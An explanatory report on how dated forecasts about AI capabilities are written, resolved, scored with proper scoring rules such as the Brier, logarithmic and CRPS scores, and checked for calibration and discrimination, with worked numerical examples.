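# How dated forecasts about AI capabilities are resolved, scored and checked for calibration

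## What a dated forecast is and what is needed to check it

A dated forecast is a statement about an event or quantity that people can check at or by a stated time. In artificial intelligence (AI), such forecasts cover things like the score a system will reach on a test, the share of working hours people will spend with an AI tool, or the year machines will match human experts. Officials and investors plan around some of these dates, so the forecasters' past accuracy matters, and people can judge it only from forecasts that could have turned out wrong.

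The forecast "There is a 20% chance that an AI system will score above 90% on benchmark X, as reported by Y, by 31 December 2027" can be checked. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. In January 2028 anyone can look up Y's figures, record whether a system scored above 90% in time, and score the 20% against that result. "Human-level AI will arrive within a few years" can't be checked this way, because nobody agreed beforehand which tasks a system must do as well as a person or how many years make "a few". Its author will never have to concede, since readers can always find some tasks that the latest system does as well as a person and others that it does badly.

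### The parts of a forecast that someone can score

The benchmark forecast has an event (a score above 90%), a date, a probability and a source for the facts. It also needs a judge, someone with the authority to rule on what happened. The forecast doesn't include one, but this matters little when the judge only has to look up a number.

Many forecasts about AI are hard to check because they don't clearly define the event. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely means an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the RAND Corporation, lists eight definitions, which range from doing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and its human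 authors checked and revised it.) The choice of words can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Two people who disagree about whether "AGI by 2030" is realistic may have different events in mind.

Metaculus is an online platform where members of the public post probabilities on questions about the future. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test, credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a question is clear enough to resolve. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because even someone who could see everything the AI will ever do could not answer it, since nobody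 has settled what counts as a goal or how to tell where one came from. Metaculus advises question writers to replace such a question with several narrower ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, and whether the dollar will lose its place as the leading reserve currency.

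A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* therefore calls for absolute dates, such as "September 26, 2021" rather than "in this century". An exact date still doesn't specify what has to happen by then. A system may have some ability inside the company that built it long before customers can use it, and longer still before any effect appears in economic statistics. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

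The probability is the part of a forecast that public statements most easily leave out. "AI will do this by 2027" could come from someone who is 55% sure or someone who is 99% sure, and if the deadline passes without the event, the second person has made a much larger mistake. A scorer who has only the sentence must either guess the probability or mark the forecast as simply right or wrong. Even with a stated probability, a single forecast is hard to judge. If an event given a 20% chance happens, the forecaster may have been badly wrong, or the estimate may have been sound and this was the one case in five. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) describes the outcome as a single draw from an unobserved distribution, which is why evaluating forecasters takes so many questions.

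A forecast needs a named source because two honest people can otherwise look up different figures. Outside evaluators often get substantially lower benchmark scores than developers report for the same models, according to Sarma and colleagues, so "above 90%" can be true by the company's figure and false by an independent one. Even a named source may not provide the figure. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had language models with web access write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and an expert forecaster reviewed a random 100 by hand. The expert concluded that three needed annulment, which means closing a question without an outcome so that no forecast on it counts. All three lacked data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the figure. Metaculus asks question writers to name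 a fallback source for this reason.

Metaculus reserves rulings on outcomes for its own administrators, though its checklist also allows an external third party to rule. Question authors may not rule on their own questions. The platform turns down most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle. That limit favours events that leave a clear record in public data over the many interesting things about AI that don't.

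Resolution criteria state which outcome counts, which source will be used, the deadline and who will judge the result. Precise criteria are hard to write. Bosse and colleagues call a question a "proto-question" if its general meaning is clear but its wording is too loose for an objective ruling. Their system generated 14,073 proto-questions, added precise criteria to each, and then discarded all but 1,499 after checks for quality, ambiguity, ease of resolution and duplication. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the remaining questions and rated 12 ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

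### Two meanings of "resolution"

The word "resolution" has two unrelated meanings. On a forecasting platform, it means the ruling on what happened, as in "the question resolved yes". In older statistical writing, it means how far a person's forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. For example, 29.1% of the 1,499 FutureSearch questions resolved yes. Someone who answered 29% to every question would have matched the observed frequency almost exactly, but their forecasts would have had no resolution in the statistical sense, because they would not have helped anyone tell which events were coming.

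"Resolution" can mean either the ruling on a forecast or a statistical property. Bosse and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling the statistical property "refinement". From here on, this report calls it "discrimination" and uses "resolution" only for the ruling.

### The forms a dated forecast takes

A forecast on a given subject can take several forms, and its form determines how it can be scored. The numbers in this table are invented.

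| Form | Example | What a scorer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no event by a date | 20% chance of a score above 90% on X by 31 December 2027 | Compare the 20% with yes or no |
| Quantity on a date | Best score on X on 31 December 2027: median 80%, with a middle half from 70% to 88% | Compare the median and the range with the actual score |
| Distribution over dates | First score above 90%: 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030, 15% never | Compare the whole spread with the actual date |
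| Bare median date | First score above 90%: 2030 | Measure the miss in years, with no idea how sure the forecaster was |
| Target | "We aim to pass 90% on X by the end of 2027" | Record whether the company met it |

It is good practice to ask forecasters for more than one number when they predict a quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and tournaments, asked its experts what share of US working hours people would spend with help from generative AI in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 18%. Each expert also gave a 25th percentile, the value they thought the outcome had a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a 75th percentile. The medians of those answers were 9% and 28%. An outcome of 27% would therefore be well above the median forecast but still inside the range that a typical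 expert considered likely.

A percentage in a forecast can be an expected vote share rather than a probability. For one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress and asked experts to forecast what share of their own panel would pick each one to describe the world in 2030. The first version of the report gave the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of that scenario. But an expert who expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid" may think it almost certain that "rapid" will lose the vote. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. Using the panel as judge makes it possible to score a forecast about a vague event, but it also means that the experts are forecasting one another's opinions.

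A forecast that gives only a median year is easy to misread. In a 2026 survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for people with a strong record in earlier tournaments and 2037 for the general public. These years don't show how uncertain each forecaster was. One expert may be nearly certain of 2029 to 2031, while another with the same median may see a fair chance that it takes until 2050. Some medians also assume that the event will happen. The forecasters with strong tournament records gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and put the chance of that at 80%. Together, these figures imply a chance of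 roughly 40% by 2047, not the 50% a reader would assume from the year alone. Murphy and colleagues avoid part of this problem on some questions by asking for the probability of one event by each of several dates.

Targets are the hardest to classify. A company that announces a goal, such as OpenAI's plan for an automated "research intern", may privately think it has a 90% or a 30% chance of reaching it. Missing the goal would mean a serious error of judgement if the company had thought 90%, but not much if it had thought 30%.

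Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they state what will follow if something else happens first. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot that asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten veterans of forecasting tournaments how fast AI progress would become under several hypothetical conditions (METR, 2025). If a condition is never met, nobody can score the forecasts that depended on it.

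### Who makes them, and who supplies the facts

Expert panels choose forecasters for their knowledge of the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the source of the working-hours forecast, had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy when it first reported. Superforecasters qualify through their record of accurate forecasts. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site. The panel has 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public also answer for comparison.

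On open platforms such as Metaculus, people choose which questions to forecast, and the platform combines their answers into a community forecast. Other forecasts appear in scenarios, which are narratives that attach dates to how AI might develop. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. AI developers also make forecasts. According to a late-2025 summary by Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the biggest AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the expert panel expected it later.

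METR and Epoch AI matter in this field mainly for the measurements used to resolve other people's forecasts. Epoch AI compiles benchmark results. METR publishes the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what the longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the longest when they answered was 1.5 hours. The institute will need METR's figures to check their forecasts.

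### Questions with answers and questions without

That time-horizon forecast has nearly everything needed to score it, but hardly anyone outside the field cares about the answer for its own sake. People want to know when AI will do most jobs, or whether it will become dangerous, and those questions have no outcome yet. AGI hasn't arrived, so no one has scored a forecast of its arrival against the event. The existing record consists of old, informal predictions. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 such predictions, in which the experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

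One way to make a broad question checkable is to sharpen it until a judge could rule on it, as forecasting platforms do, but this changes the question. To ask about AGI, a platform has to pick concrete, verifiable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues argue that these set a narrower and easier target than most people mean by the term. If so, the platforms' dates will tend to be earlier than those from surveys that leave the idea broad.

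The other response is to score people on short-term questions and rely on the long-term forecasts of those who do well. This is the more promising of the two because many short-term questions can be scored, but it assumes that skill carries over to longer ones. Skill at predicting whether AI will beat a benchmark next year may help little with forecasts over twenty years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together to forecast long-term risks to humanity, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Other questions from the tournament stay open until 2030. The institute writes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that only then can it compare the same people's accuracy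 over short periods with their accuracy over five to eight years. Many AGI forecasts cover much longer periods.

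## Proper scoring rules and what they reward

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Most recent work treats that number as a penalty, so lower is better. The choice of formula affects forecasts as well as scores, because anyone who knows the formula can adjust their answers to it. Under some rules, a person who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a better score by forecasting 0%.

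A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, because their expected penalty, calculated from those beliefs, is lowest when they report them truthfully. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The computer scientist John McCarthy first stated the condition clearly in 1956.

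### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI system will pass some test by the deadline with probability q, and reports the probability p. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the system passes and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is therefore (1 − p)² if the system passes and p² if it fails. The forecaster expects these with probabilities q and 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

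q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability p affects the expected penalty only through the term (p − q)², where q is the forecaster's actual belief. This term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 0% raises it to 0.30. The 0.21 comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the event, and no report can remove it.

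Trading profit is not a proper scoring rule. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score partly because an agent can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, regardless of how good its forecasts are.

### Simple scores that hide or reward false certainty

The linear score is the distance between the report and the outcome, |outcome − p|, which the Brier score squares. For a forecaster who believes the event has probability q, its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). For a belief of 30% this is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting 0% for any event they think less likely than not and 100% for any event they think more likely than not.

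Scoring forecasters by the share of their predictions that came true has a related fault. A forecast counts as correct if the forecaster put more than half the probability on what happened, no matter how much more. The table gives the expected penalties for someone who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening.

| Report | Brier score | Linear score | Expected share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
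| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 45% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last column, no report does better than the honest one, but every other report below 50% does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore class this score as proper but not strictly proper.

They also show how badly a linear score can mislead on real data. They used 16,015 sets of 48-hour forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made up of five runs of a weather model. They centred a bell curve on the average of the five runs and tested different widths, measured as multiples of the spread among the runs. Typical errors were about 1.55 times that spread. Four proper scores were best at multiples between 1.62 and 2.41. The linear score, which for a numerical forecast is the height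 of the curve at the observed value, was best at 0.05. A curve that narrow is almost a spike, and it would imply that the pressure was nearly certain when it was not.

A linear score can also rank an overconfident forecaster above an ideal one. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. One hypothetical forecaster, the ideal one, made the best possible use of the available information. Another had the same information but assumed that the last stage of each product's life was half as long and half as variable as it really was. The linear score ranked this overconfident forecaster first of five, while two strictly proper scores ranked the ideal forecaster first.

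The Forecasting Research Institute devised the Brier Index to make the Brier score easier to read. The index is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage, so always saying 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds prefer it to percentage correct, which would give a perfect score to someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't, although those forecasts are barely better than a coin toss.

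The index is not strictly proper, as a reader pointed out in a comment. It was described as strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. With a single question, the index is 1 minus the linear score, so the best report is again 0% or 100%. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant or adding a constant keeps it proper, but taking its square root doesn't. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, because one answer hardly moves the average and the square root is close to a straight line over such a small range. With hundreds of questions, it makes little practical difference.

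### How the logarithmic score treats a surprise

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it differs sharply from the Brier score when an unlikely event occurs. If one forecaster gave the event 1% and another gave it 10%, their Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.81 make them look almost equally wrong, while their logarithmic scores are 4.61 and 2.30. A forecast of 0.1% would have a Brier score of about 0.998, and a forecast of 0% would score exactly 1. The logarithmic penalty for 0% is infinite, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

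The gap of 2.30 between the two forecasters is the natural logarithm of 10, because one thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. Gneiting and Raftery note that the difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores equals what statisticians call the weight of evidence for one set of forecasts over the other.

How much the gap between 1% and 10% should matter depends on how people will use the forecasts. Suppose each user takes a precaution once the probability passes some threshold, which is low for an easy precaution against a disaster and higher for a burdensome one. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The logarithmic score therefore suits forecasts of rare catastrophes, where a user might prepare at 10% but not at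 1%.

The Brier score is the safer choice when no single question should dominate the result, or when some questions may be resolved incorrectly. If a judge mistakenly resolves a question yes, a forecaster who sensibly gave it 0.1% loses 1.0 under the Brier rule and 6.9 under the logarithmic rule. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score.

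Two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently, however many questions there are. If 7 of 100 long-shot questions resolve yes, a forecaster who said 1% every time has a better Brier score than one who said 20% every time (0.069 against 0.082) but a worse logarithmic score (0.332 against 0.320). Someone who said 7% every time would have beaten both under either rule. A proper rule ensures only that accurate probabilities score best in the long run, so whoever compares imperfect forecasters should choose the rule before seeing the results.

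### Scoring a forecast of a number

When the forecast concerns a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2027, the logarithmic score looks only at the probability given to the exact value that occurs. It gives no credit for putting a high probability on values close by. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. To calculate it, turn the forecast into a yes/no forecast for every possible threshold ("Will the score be 70 or less?", "71 or less?" and so on), take the Brier score at each one, and add them up along the whole scale. In symbols,

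CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, y is the actual value, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that the best benchmark score will be 70, a 50% chance that it will be 80 and a 25% chance that it will be 90. The actual score is 85. The continuous ranked probability score uses the forecast probability that the result is at or below each value. The right answer is 0 for values below 85 and 1 for values from 85 up. Between 70 and 80 the forecast probability is 0.25, which adds 10 × 0.25² = 0.625. Between 80 and 85 it is 0.75, which adds 5 × 0.75² = 2.8125. Between 85 and 90 it is still 0.75, but the right answer is now 1, so this adds 5 × 0.25² = 0.3125. The total is 3.75.

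The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, here benchmark points. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare a full distribution with a point forecast.

| Actual score | CRPS of the spread-out forecast | CRPS of a forecast of exactly 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 85 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95 | 11.25 | 15 |

Many panels, including the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, ask only for a few percentiles. The quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, scores each percentile separately. If a forecaster says the outcome has a probability α of falling below x, the penalty is α(y − x) when the outcome y is above x and (1 − α)(x − y) when it is below. For a 75th percentile of 88, an actual score of 92 gives a penalty of 0.75 × 4 = 3, while an actual score of 84 gives 0.25 × 4 = 1. Because the penalty is three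 times as large when the outcome is above the forecast by the same distance, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by choosing a value they think the outcome will exceed only one time in four. At the median, the penalty is half the absolute error in either direction.

Adding the losses for the 25th and 75th percentiles gives a loss for the range between them. Taggart and colleagues show that this sum equals a quarter of the range's width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the actual score is 92, a range of 70 to 88 has a loss of 8.5, with 4.5 from its width and 4 from the miss. A wider range of 60 to 95 contains the outcome but has a loss of 8.75. If the actual score were 84, both ranges would contain it, and their losses would be 4.5 and 8.75. Forecasters therefore can't minimize their loss just by giving ranges wide enough to contain any likely outcome.

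Averages across several quantities need care because the errors may be in different units, such as benchmark points and dollars. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasting systems, divides each numerical penalty by the size of the outcome. This makes the penalties comparable, but it gives a miss more weight when the outcome is small, so a forecaster who knew the formula would lower every estimate slightly. Dividing by a figure fixed in advance avoids this problem. Forecasters can also rank differently on numerical and yes/no questions. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on forecasts about a simulated world, some models with good Brier scores ranked lower on a rescaled CRPS.

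### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.10 may be impressive or poor, depending on the questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, the baseline given in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system. That baseline is easy to beat. Someone who knows only that a fraction b of the questions will resolve yes, and gives b every time, scores b(1 − b). Of the 1,499 questions that FutureSearch's system wrote, 29.1% resolved yes, so that constant answer would have scored 0.206. On a set of rare events where 5% resolve yes, it scores just under 0.05. A score of 0.10 would therefore be very good on the FutureSearch questions but worse than a constant answer on the rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

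For AI capabilities, the natural baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60, up 10 points from a year ago. The no-change forecast for next year is 60 and the trend forecast is 70. If the actual score is 74, an expert whose median forecast was 68 has missed by 6 points, much better than no change (14) but worse than the trend (4). Beating "no change" is weak evidence of skill in a field where scores rise quickly. The trend is a more demanding baseline, since people can extend a trend line without expert knowledge.

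A trend baseline depends on choices, however, which people should make before the outcome is known. Kučinskas and colleagues drew a straight line through the results of the best language models to estimate when they would match superforecasters. The line reached parity in March 2027 using Brier scores, but in May 2027 using the Brier Index, which contains the same information on a different scale. The result also depends on when the trend starts and how the forecaster handles a benchmark that can't go above 100. A fair trend baseline also needs a spread, perhaps taken from the errors of earlier trend forecasts. In the CRPS example, a forecast spread around 80 beat a forecast of exactly 80 when the actual score was 85.

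Many reports express the comparison as a skill score, which is the improvement on the baseline divided by the baseline's penalty. A skill score of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 1 means perfect. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a study of luck and skill in prediction tournaments, states that such a score remains proper, while Gneiting and Raftery say that skill scores are generally improper. Both can be right, depending on the baseline. A baseline that always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so dividing by it only changes the scale. A baseline of 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. On a single question, dividing by those figures would make the forecaster's penalty count 81 times as much if the event doesn't happen, and someone who believed 10% would do best to report about 0.1%. This incentive to misreport fades as the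 number of independent questions grows. Subtracting the baseline's penalty without dividing avoids it, since the forecaster's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

### Forecasters who answer different questions

Two average scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions. On open platforms they usually don't, and people can then improve their average Brier score by choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this using an honest forecaster's expected penalty, q(1 − q). Suppose a forecaster has an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8. A question with a true probability of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24, even for someone who knows that probability exactly, so answering it makes the forecaster's average worse in expectation. The same holds for every question with a probability between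 20% and 80%, so a forecaster who wants to protect their average should skip them all. If they answer the 40% question with a forecast of 45%, their average gets worse whatever happens, because the lowest possible penalty is 0.45², or about 0.20.

The rule still meets the definition of proper, because forecasters maximize their expected score on any question they answer by reporting the probability they believe. But it lets them skip uncertain questions, which are the ones other people most need help with.

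A common remedy is to score people relative to others on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on each question and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people. This also accounts for the information available at the time, so an early forecaster isn't at a disadvantage to someone who answered a month later with more news.

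A platform that ranks people by a relative score, such as their average advantage over the crowd, gives them an incentive to skip questions on which the crowd is already confident and right. When the crowd says 5% and the event is certain not to happen, a perfect forecast of 0% gains only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to average an advantage of 0.05 or more, so even a perfect forecast on such a question would lower their average.

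Ranking people by their total advantage removes that problem but rewards copying. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the subject enters their average, 40%. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the newcomer's is 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while the newcomer's is 0.16. The newcomer gains 0.04 either way. Whenever the others disagree, the penalty for their average forecast is lower than the average of their penalties. A high total may therefore show only that someone copied the crowd on many questions.

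Another approach is to adjust each score for the question's estimated difficulty. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasting, does this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjusted score as the Brier score minus the question's estimated difficulty plus the average difficulty of a reference set. For questions built from datasets, the difficulty estimate comes from the results of all the forecasting methods on the benchmark. If the average difficulty is 0.15, a Brier score of 0.20 on a question with difficulty 0.25 becomes 0.10, while a score of 0.08 on a question with difficulty 0.03 becomes 0.20.

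ForecastBench's comparison of people with machines relies on this adjustment. When the institute introduced the Brier Index, superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.086, against 0.103 for the best language models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems now answer different ones. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI, but the objection is sound. If the adjustment misjudged the difference in difficulty between the two sets by 0.017, the error would be as large as the reported gap.

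## Calibration, discrimination and how many questions it takes to show them

When two forecasters answer the same questions, their average Brier scores show who did better but not why. A poor score can come from miscalibration, where the stated probabilities are too high or too low, or from poor discrimination, where the forecaster can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### What the two terms mean

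Forecasts are calibrated if, for every probability p that the forecaster uses, the events given p happen with probability p. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, writes this as a conditional probability:

P(event happens | forecast = p) = p.

Discrimination is how much the observed frequency of events differs from one forecast value to another. Suppose events forecast at 10% happen 2% of the time and events forecast at 70% happen 95% of the time. These forecasts are poorly calibrated, but they discriminate well because they separate events that rarely happen from events that nearly always do.

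A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who answers every question with the base rate (the overall share that resolve yes), like the person who answered 29% to all the FutureSearch questions, is calibrated but has no discrimination. As Bröcker points out, the base rate is always a calibrated forecast, so calibration alone is not hard to achieve.

### Splitting the Brier score

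In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score is the sum of three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate them, put all the questions with the same stated probability into one group. Call the stated probability of group k p_k, the number of questions in it n_k, and the share of them that happened o_k. With N questions altogether, of which a share ō happened,

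- miscalibration = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − o_k)²
- discrimination = (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

The next table applies this to 20 invented questions, each asking whether an AI system will pass some benchmark threshold by the end of the year.

| Stated probability | Questions | Happened | Observed frequency | Miscalibration sum | Discrimination sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 | 10 × 0.3² = 0.90 |
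| 40% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 | 5 × 0.5² = 1.25 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.20 |

Dividing the sums by 20 gives a miscalibration of 0.025 and a discrimination of 0.11. Half the events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.165. Someone who said 50% every time would have had no miscalibration and no discrimination, and would have scored 0.25. (They would also have needed to know beforehand that half the events would happen.)

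*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) explains the parts as differences between scores. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of its group would have lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.14. The difference of 0.025 is the miscalibration. The corrected forecasts score 0.11 better than a constant forecast of 50%, and that difference is the discrimination.

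Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. A user who learns that a forecaster's 10% usually means 20% can adjust the number, but no adjustment can make the forecasts informative if the forecaster always states the base rate. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, scored four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in the summer of 2016. The forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant base rate. Their discrimination was the second best of the four (0.044), but their miscalibration was 0.066. Without that miscalibration they would have scored 0.200, better than the best method's actual score of 0.206. The 0.200 is optimistic, because the correction uses the same outcomes that it is scored on.

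Overstating the probability of one group of events can outweigh a forecaster's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes a hypothetical forecaster of equally common events with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. The forecaster states the first five probabilities correctly but says 100% whenever the true probability is 55%. The miscalibration is 0.034 and the discrimination is 0.029, so this forecaster scores worse than someone who says 30% every time.

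Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts, so the logarithmic score does too. Arnold and colleagues give a version of this decomposition for the continuous ranked probability score.

### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of each group against its stated probability. ("Reliability" is an older word for calibration.) A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The three groups in the table all lie above it, because events happened more often than the forecaster said.

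Grouping by stated probability works only when many forecasts share the same value. If the forecasts are 31%, 33% and 34%, each group holds one question, and its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins, such as 20% to 30%, but the result depends on where the bins begin and end. A forecast of 29% shares a bin with 21% if there are ten equal bins, but with 31% if there are nine. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for one of the Niamey methods with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different pictures. Binning can also keep the parts of a Brier score from adding up exactly to the score itself. When Siegert split the score of some temperature forecasts using ten bins, the parts added up to 0.0875, while the Brier score was 0.0868.

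Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that chooses the bins from the data. It assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities don't happen less often than events with lower ones. It then uses isotonic regression to fit the best curve that never falls. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. You sort the forecasts by probability and write each outcome as 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, you replace both with their average, and you keep merging until the values never fall. Here is the calculation for six invented forecasts.

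| Forecast | 5% | 15% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final values | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

CORP has merged the three middle forecasts into one bin with an observed frequency of 33%, without anyone choosing the bin's edges. No other correction that keeps the forecasts in order would score better on the same data under any proper scoring rule. The miscalibration and discrimination calculated from these corrected values are never negative, and they combine with the uncertainty to give the exact score. For the 20 benchmark questions, where the observed frequency rises with the forecast, CORP gives the same three numbers as Murphy's formula.

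Murphy's formula and CORP produce different discrimination scores for a forecaster who gets everything backwards. Suppose half the events happen, and the forecaster gave 10% to all of those and 90% to all the rest. Discrimination is the highest possible under Murphy's formula, because a user could reverse the forecasts, but zero under CORP, because its calibration curve isn't allowed to fall as the forecast probability rises.

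CORP can't make up for having too few questions. In the six-forecast example, it corrects 60% and 90% to 100% based on one event each. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add a band around the diagonal. They simulate outcomes many times as though every stated probability were right, recompute the curve each time, and mark the region where 90% of the values fall. A real curve that stays inside the band is not evidence of miscalibration. The method relies on the questions being independent, or at least interchangeable, which is a serious limitation for forecasts about AI.

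### Checking ranges and full distributions

For numerical forecasts, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. About half the outcomes should fall between a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles, and about 90% should fall inside the 90% ranges.

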